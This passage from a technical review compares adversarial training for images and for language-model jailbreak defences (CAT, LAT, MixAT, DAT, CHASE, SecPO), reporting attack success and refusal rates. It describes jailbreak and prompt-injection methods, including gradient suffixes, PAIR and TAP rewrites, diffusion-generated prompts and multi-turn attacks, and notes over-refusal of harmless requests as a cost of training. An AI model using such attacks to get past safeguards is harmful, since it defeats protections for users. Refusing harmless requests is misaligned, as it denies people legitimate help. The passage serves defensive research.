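- JPEG, which alters the frequency coefficients of a compressed image,
- Elastic, which warps the image,
- Wood, which overlays a pattern of rings,
- Glitch, which greys the image out and shifts its colour channels within horizontal bars,
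- Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons,
- Pixel, which averages the colours within blocks,
- Snow, which adds snowflakes, and
- Gabor, which covers the image with patches of striped noise.

Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that alters an image x according to settings δ. PGD adjusts these settings within an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit, so it might change the brightness of each snowflake instead of each pixel. Choosing the settings with PGD instead of at random lowers an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 55.2% to 1.6%.

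The overall score, unforeseen adversarial accuracy (UA2), is the mean accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. People can see many of these changes but can still recognise the picture. In a multiple-choice test, human raters identified 95.4% of the original images and 91.2% of the altered ones. UA2 therefore measures robustness to changes that preserve the label, a wider set than the imperceptible changes PAT is meant to cover.

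| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | ResNet-50, ℓ2 | ViT-base, ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-V2-large | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
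| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 |
| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 27.7 |

*Accuracy in percent on ImageNet, from Kang and colleagues. Models with a norm after their name had adversarial training on that norm.*

Kang and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training because of its higher UA2, 13.9% against 10.0%. But the whole difference comes from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.4%. A plausible explanation for the JPEG gap is that many small changes to frequency coefficients can add up at a single pixel and exceed an ℓ∞ limit there, while the overall ℓ2 distance stays moderate. ℓ2 training also led on CIFAR-10, by 45.8% to 41.5%. That lead disappeared for models trained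 on a generated dataset about a thousand times larger, with ℓ2 training scoring 51.2% and ℓ∞ training 51.5%.

The architecture and its pretraining matter more than the choice of norm. ViT-base, a transformer trained on ℓ∞ attacks, scores 25.8 and has much higher clean accuracy than either adversarially trained ResNet-50.

### A high score without adversarial training

DINOv2, a large model that learned general features from a huge collection of unlabelled photographs, has the highest score in the table. It had no adversarial training. The paper lists DINOv2's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 as 27.7% in one table and 15.3% in another. The second figure is almost certainly correct. The eight accuracies above have a mean of 27.7%, so that number is the UA2 score, and a separate test of DINOv2 also gives 15.3%.

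Even 15.3% is too high, because it comes from ordinary PGD. Two stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0%. Under PGD, its accuracy fell only from 16.7% at 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, and such a small change with radius is a common sign that an attack is failing for reasons other than robustness. The two AutoAttack attacks lowered the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 at 4/255 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) also tested unmodified DINOv2 models with AutoAttack and measured accuracies between 0.3% and 1.9%.

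This also casts doubt on the UA2 score, since all eight core attacks search with PGD. A stronger search might lower DINOv2's 27.7% by a lot. DINOv2 also leads the ViT-base model only because of one attack, Kaleidoscope. Without it, ViT-base averages 28.3% and DINOv2 25.1%.

ConvNeXt-V2-large provides better evidence that ordinary pretraining helps. PGD evidently works on this model, since it reduces accuracy to 0.0% under both ℓ∞ and JPEG attacks, but accuracy under elastic warps is still 39.1%. Kang and colleagues also compared ConvNeXt-V2 with its predecessor at equal sizes. The newer version adds self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, and a new normalisation layer. At 198 million parameters, its UA2 was 19.1, against 10.6 for the older version. Size also helped, since a ConvNeXt-V2 with 28.6 million parameters scored 9.8.

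### PAT and union training on the new attacks

Kang and colleagues tested PAT on ImageNet-100 to save computation.

| Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| ℓ2 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |

*Results in percent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, from Kang and colleagues.*

The paper's main text reports that PAT leads the best norm-trained model by 3.6 points, but the table shows a lead of only 1.2. This is much smaller than the six to nine points by which PAT beat ℓ2 training on average in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that many of the new attacks are visible and lie well outside PAT's training set. The ℓ2 baseline also used a large radius of about 18.8, nearly four times the one used for the full ImageNet. PAT has higher clean accuracy than the ℓ2-trained model.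 Variation regularisation adds 3.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6.

They tested union training only on CIFAR-10, using Madaan and colleagues' method. It reached a UA2 of 51.1%, which the main text compares with 21.4% for the best norm-trained model. That baseline is too low. An ℓ∞-trained model in the same experiment scored 39.8%, and the ℓ2-trained model mentioned above scored 45.8%, so the true gain is five or six points.

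Some of that gain may come from extra data. The union-trained model's clean accuracy, 88.9%, matches that of the MultiRobustBench version trained with extra data, while the version trained without it reached 81.5%. The single-norm models trained on the much larger generated dataset scored slightly higher than the union-trained model, at 51.2% and 51.5%, and were more accurate on clean images.

PixMix, a simpler addition that augments training data by blending photographs with complex patterns, also helped. It raised the UA2 of an ℓ∞-trained model from 41.4% to 47.4% and its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Without adversarial training, PixMix reached a UA2 of only 15.0%.

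Jiang and Singh ran a more controlled test of whether training on three norms helps against other attacks. They used one network design, WideResNet-28-10, and six attacks outside those norms: fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic warps, JPEG, and an ℓ0 attack, which limits how many pixels may change.

| Training | Mean of six | Union of six |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| ℓ2 | 47.5 | 16.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 46.2 | 19.1 |
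| E-AT | 49.4 | 21.9 |
| MAX | 49.6 | 24.4 |
| RAMP | 50.9 | 26.1 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, from Jiang and Singh.*

Every method that trains on more than one norm beats every single-norm model on both measures. Training on several norms reduces a model's worst weaknesses, so the gain is larger in union accuracy, where RAMP beats ℓ∞ training by seven points. RAMP does worst against snow, but it keeps 40.2% accuracy there, while every single-norm model falls below 33%. However, RAMP does worse than ℓ2 training against fog and ℓ0 attacks.

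The same experiment includes a model designed for natural corruptions. Its mean accuracy of 42.7% is only a few points below the others', but JPEG attacks succeed on every image, so its union accuracy is zero.

Jiang and Singh didn't include PAT. Their six attacks would be good for comparing the strategies, since none is a norm attack from the union or an LPIPS attack. Both strategies would need the same network and training data, and similar clean accuracy. Changing the LPIPS bound adjusts PAT's clean accuracy.

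### Robust models in general, and purification

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) evaluated 706 robust models in *OODRobustBench*, using six unforeseen threat models and 23 shifts in the kind of image. They found that a model's robustness under familiar conditions largely predicts its robustness under unfamiliar ones. From this, they predict that existing methods are unlikely to become highly robust to such shifts. The most promising changes they identified are extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and certain kinds of regularisation. All of these can be added to either strategy, and the findings on the first three are consistent with the ImageNet-UA results.

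Developers of purification argue for a different approach, cleaning an image before classifying it. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purification transfers better between norms than adversarial training does, and includes PAT among the methods it finds limited. It also reports that adversarial training holds up better against different attacks within the same norm. This second result affects how to interpret the first, because a defence that looks robust under one attack may fail under another that searches the same perturbation set better. MultiRobustBench excludes defences that run an optimisation while classifying, as some purifiers do, because its attacks may not measure their robustness accurately.

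## Does the same choice arise for language models?

Much the same choice arises for language models. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway, and adversarial training can make jailbreaks less likely to work. Developers can train on prompts from several known attack methods, as in union training, or perturb the numbers a model computes from a prompt, hoping to cover attacks that nobody has listed. Combining the two has worked better than either alone, but a new kind of attack still succeeded on about three quarters of requests against one model trained both ways.

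A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through a series of layers. The numbers these layers produce are the model's hidden, or latent, activations. An ordinary user can change only the tokens, but a developer can change the tokens, embeddings or activations during training.

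Known text attacks fall into a few classes. Suffix attacks such as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) use the model's gradients to find a string of tokens to add to a request. Other attacks rephrase the request. PAP does this using a fixed list of persuasion strategies, while PAIR and TAP use a second language model to revise the prompt based on the target's replies. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and people also write jailbreaks by hand.

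### Searching over text

R2D2, an early method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on GCG suffixes. Finding them is slow because PGD can't move gradually from one token to another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

Robustness gained by training on one text attack also carries over unevenly to others. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained spam classifiers with up to about 12 billion parameters on GCG suffixes. The classifiers also became robust to BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. Large models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the attack string 90% of the way through the text, while small models kept less. No model, regardless of size, was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning.

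### Perturbing the embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) avoid the search over text. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the prompt, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, where ε is between 5% and 10% of the average embedding norm.

1. Take a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful response ŷ.
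2. Use ten gradient steps to find the permitted δ that makes ŷ most likely.
3. Update the model to lower −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ), where x + δ stands for the perturbed embeddings.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The first term in step 3 makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful response less likely. The second term could keep falling without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues greatly weaken each term's effect once that term is low enough. The procedure is still min-max training, but the attacker aims for one particular harmful response instead of any error.

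Each attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes for R2D2. One training update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues report using at least 299 times less computation than R2D2 over the whole training run.

All text attacks are unseen for a model trained this way, but its robustness carried over to some of them. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) later reported the reverse for released versions of both models, with PAIR succeeding 42.5% of the time against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. Both teams used only 40 requests, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal, so the results probably depend heavily on how testers run PAIR.

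Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to embedding attacks and robustness to GCG. A correlation that high with a p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four data points, and these all come from variants of one model.

### Perturbing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack to a deeper layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed it as a defence against failures that developers haven't found. They split the model into early layers f, which turn an input into activations, and later layers g, which turn activations into an output. The objective is

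min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

PGD finds δ as usual. Casper and colleagues also clip every altered activation to the range that occurs naturally in the current batch, which helps keep the attack out of irrelevant states. They hoped that attacking deeper layers, which represent more abstract concepts, would make it easier to trigger a failure without finding the input that causes it.

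Casper and colleagues first tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on an ImageNet classifier, using 18 of Kang and colleagues' attacks, none of which were used in training. LAT improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by 68% more than training on pixel changes did, measured by the area under the trade-off curve. On a text classifier tested with human-written attacks, its advantage over embedding-space training was only 1.1%. Casper and colleagues also trained a chat model but did not test it against jailbreaks.

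*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to jailbreaks. The attack targets a specific harmful response, as in CAT, and perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. It changes only the activations at the prompt's tokens, with a separate ℓ2 bound for each layer. The model then trains with the same two-part loss on refusals and harmful responses.

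Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding attacks. The combined method took nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. On Llama3-8B, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 14.3% with refusal training alone to 3.3%, and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. The success rate of prefilling attacks, which supply the beginning of the model's answer, fell from 13.5% to 6.8%. Training included no text attacks, so all three were unseen. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding attacks.

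Later tests were less favourable. Dékány and colleagues found that, for 40% of requests, at least one of their attacks succeeded against the released Llama3-8B model. The figure rose to 67.5% against a version they retrained with the public code. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, an attacker model trained to discover new strategies succeeded 57% of the time against a LAT-trained model, although it had developed those strategies against a different model.

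### Combining text and embedding attacks

*MixAT* is the closest match to the comparison between strategies for images. Dékány and colleagues trained models on PAP rewrites, on embedding perturbations, and on both. One version of the combined training, DualAT, picks one of the two attacks for each batch, much like random choice in union training. The other, MixAT, often rewrites the prompt and then perturbs the rewritten prompt's embeddings, so it trains on combinations outside the union, like the composite attacks on images.

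| Training | PAP | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Human-written | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| PAP rewrites | 2.5 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 25.0 | 55.0 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
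| DualAT | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

*Attack success in percent on Zephyr-7B, from Dékány and colleagues; lower is better except in the last column. "Any attack" also covers direct requests and AutoDAN. The CAT model is their own retrained version.*

Of the two models trained on a single text attack, R2D2 stops every GCG attack but fails to stop most PAP attacks, and the model trained on PAP does the reverse. DualAT keeps the protection of both PAP and embedding training, so the trade-off between attacks that appears for images is hard to see here. However, the test has only 40 requests, so each one changes the score by 2.5 percentage points and smaller losses would not show.

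MixAT's clearest gains are against PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request as PAP does. GCG is a harder test of transfer, and MixAT does no better than CAT against it on average. GCG succeeds 12.5% of the time against both on Zephyr-7B and 5.0% against both on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama3-8B it succeeds 22.5% of the time against MixAT and 7.5% against CAT, while on Qwen2.5-32B it succeeds 7.5% of the time against MixAT and 12.5% against CAT. Adding a few GCG prompts to training largely fixes this weakness, but training then takes about eight times as long.

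The last column shows the percentage of XSTest requests that each model answered. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal excessive refusals. Zephyr-7B trained with MixAT answered 74.0%, but the other three models trained with MixAT answered between 40% and 47%. The undefended models answered at least 98%.

### A new kind of attack

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested these defences against an attack that none of them had used in training. The attacker gives a harmful response to a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, and the model generates natural-sounding prompts that might have led to that response.

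| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Diffusion | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Diffusion prompts and embeddings (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

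*Attack success in percent on Llama3-8B over 100 harmful requests, from Hu and colleagues; lower is better except in the last column. "Any attack" also covers repeated direct requests.*

CAT and LAT stop nearly all the random variations and most of the GCG and PAIR attacks, but the diffusion attack succeeds against them almost as often as against the undefended model. MixAT does only slightly better, despite training on rewrites, suffixes and embeddings.

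Hu and colleagues blame the training prompts more than the perturbation set. They think perturbing the embeddings of a few hundred requests leaves out many ordinary ways of asking for the same thing. Their method, DAT, therefore applies embedding attacks to prompts generated by the diffusion model. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from one to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

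However, DAT trains on prompts from the same kind of generator that the diffusion attack uses, so it has effectively seen that attack. On GCG, PAIR and random variations, which DAT didn't train on, it does about as well as CAT. DAT's large lead in the "any attack" column therefore comes from covering one more known attack, much like adding another perturbation set to a union.

Attacks can also differ in how many messages they use. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), expert testers who spread their attempts over several messages succeeded against four defences much more often than six automated attacks did. Developers had evaluated those defences mainly on single prompts.

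### Training against a learned attacker

Text training can also become broader if a model generates the attacks. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning without showing it any known jailbreaks, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the prompts it found. On five attacks not used in this training, the average harmfulness of the responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. Using PAIR prompts in the same procedure reduced it by 28.6%, even though PAIR was one of the five test attacks.

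The gains were largest against AutoDAN, PAP and TAP, and two further rounds raised the average reduction to 76.0%. The attacker mostly found fictional and role-playing framings, which are common in known jailbreaks, so some of the held-out attacks may not have been very new to the model. Translation attacks became more effective on one of the two test sets, but their harmfulness score stayed low, at 0.115. The model also answered only 44.4% of XSTest and lost almost two points out of ten on a general conversation benchmark.

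Training on a larger union of attacks doesn't always help. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Training it on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG together gave an average rejection rate of 96.6%. Training it on only one of the three gave average rates between 96.4% and 98.3%, with slightly more unnecessary refusals. A defence with a high average could still be weak against one type of attack.

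The strongest recent result for text training concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on injections that PAIR had refined over up to 240 attempts. They then tested it with stronger attacks, the most effective of which succeeded on 8.8% of tasks when given 800 attempts per task, compared with 78.8% against an earlier defence trained on fixed, simple injections. Part of the gain comes from a new training loss.

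Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks, plausibly because the right response to an injection is the one the model would have given without it, so training against injections doesn't encourage refusals. That advantage doesn't extend to jailbreaks, where the user's own request is harmful.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

An attacker who wants to fool people as well as a classifier has to keep an image looking the same. But a jailbreak can be long and obviously strange, since the attacker is usually the user. Hu and colleagues therefore treat prompts as triggers for harmful responses and don't require an attack to preserve a prompt's meaning.

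A language model can also resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, whereas an image classifier that gives every image the same label has low robust accuracy. Attack success rates should therefore be reported with a measure of helpfulness, and the results depend on which measure is used. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Llama3-8B model answered 99.8% of harmless requests written by GPT-4, while Dékány and colleagues found that the released LAT model answered 63.6% of XSTest. Even the same test can give different results in different evaluations. The undefended Llama3-8B answered 98.0% of XSTest in Dékány and colleagues' evaluation and 66.0% in Hu and colleagues'.

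Researchers have no accepted distance for deciding which prompts an attacker may use. For images, the learned distance LPIPS at least roughly tracks what people notice. Casper and colleagues say that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Hu and colleagues set the radius of their embedding attack to infinity and limited only the number of steps.

Perceptual adversarial training includes many of its test attacks in its perturbation set, but CAT's "broader" set of embedding perturbations doesn't contain the attacks it is meant to cover. An embedding perturbation keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't add a suffix or produce a longer rewrite, and CAT's bound is probably too small to turn one token into another. CAT therefore depends on robustness generalizing to attacks outside the set it trains on.

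Conversely, a perturbed embedding or activation may match no possible prompt. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the attacker can trigger failures that nobody has found an input for. Kireev and colleagues accepted the same kind of mismatch for images when they perturbed activations directly. But a language model may learn to refuse in states that only harmless requests produce, which could contribute to the low XSTest scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model in Markasserithodi and colleagues' experiment was trained only on text and still refused more than half of the harmless requests.
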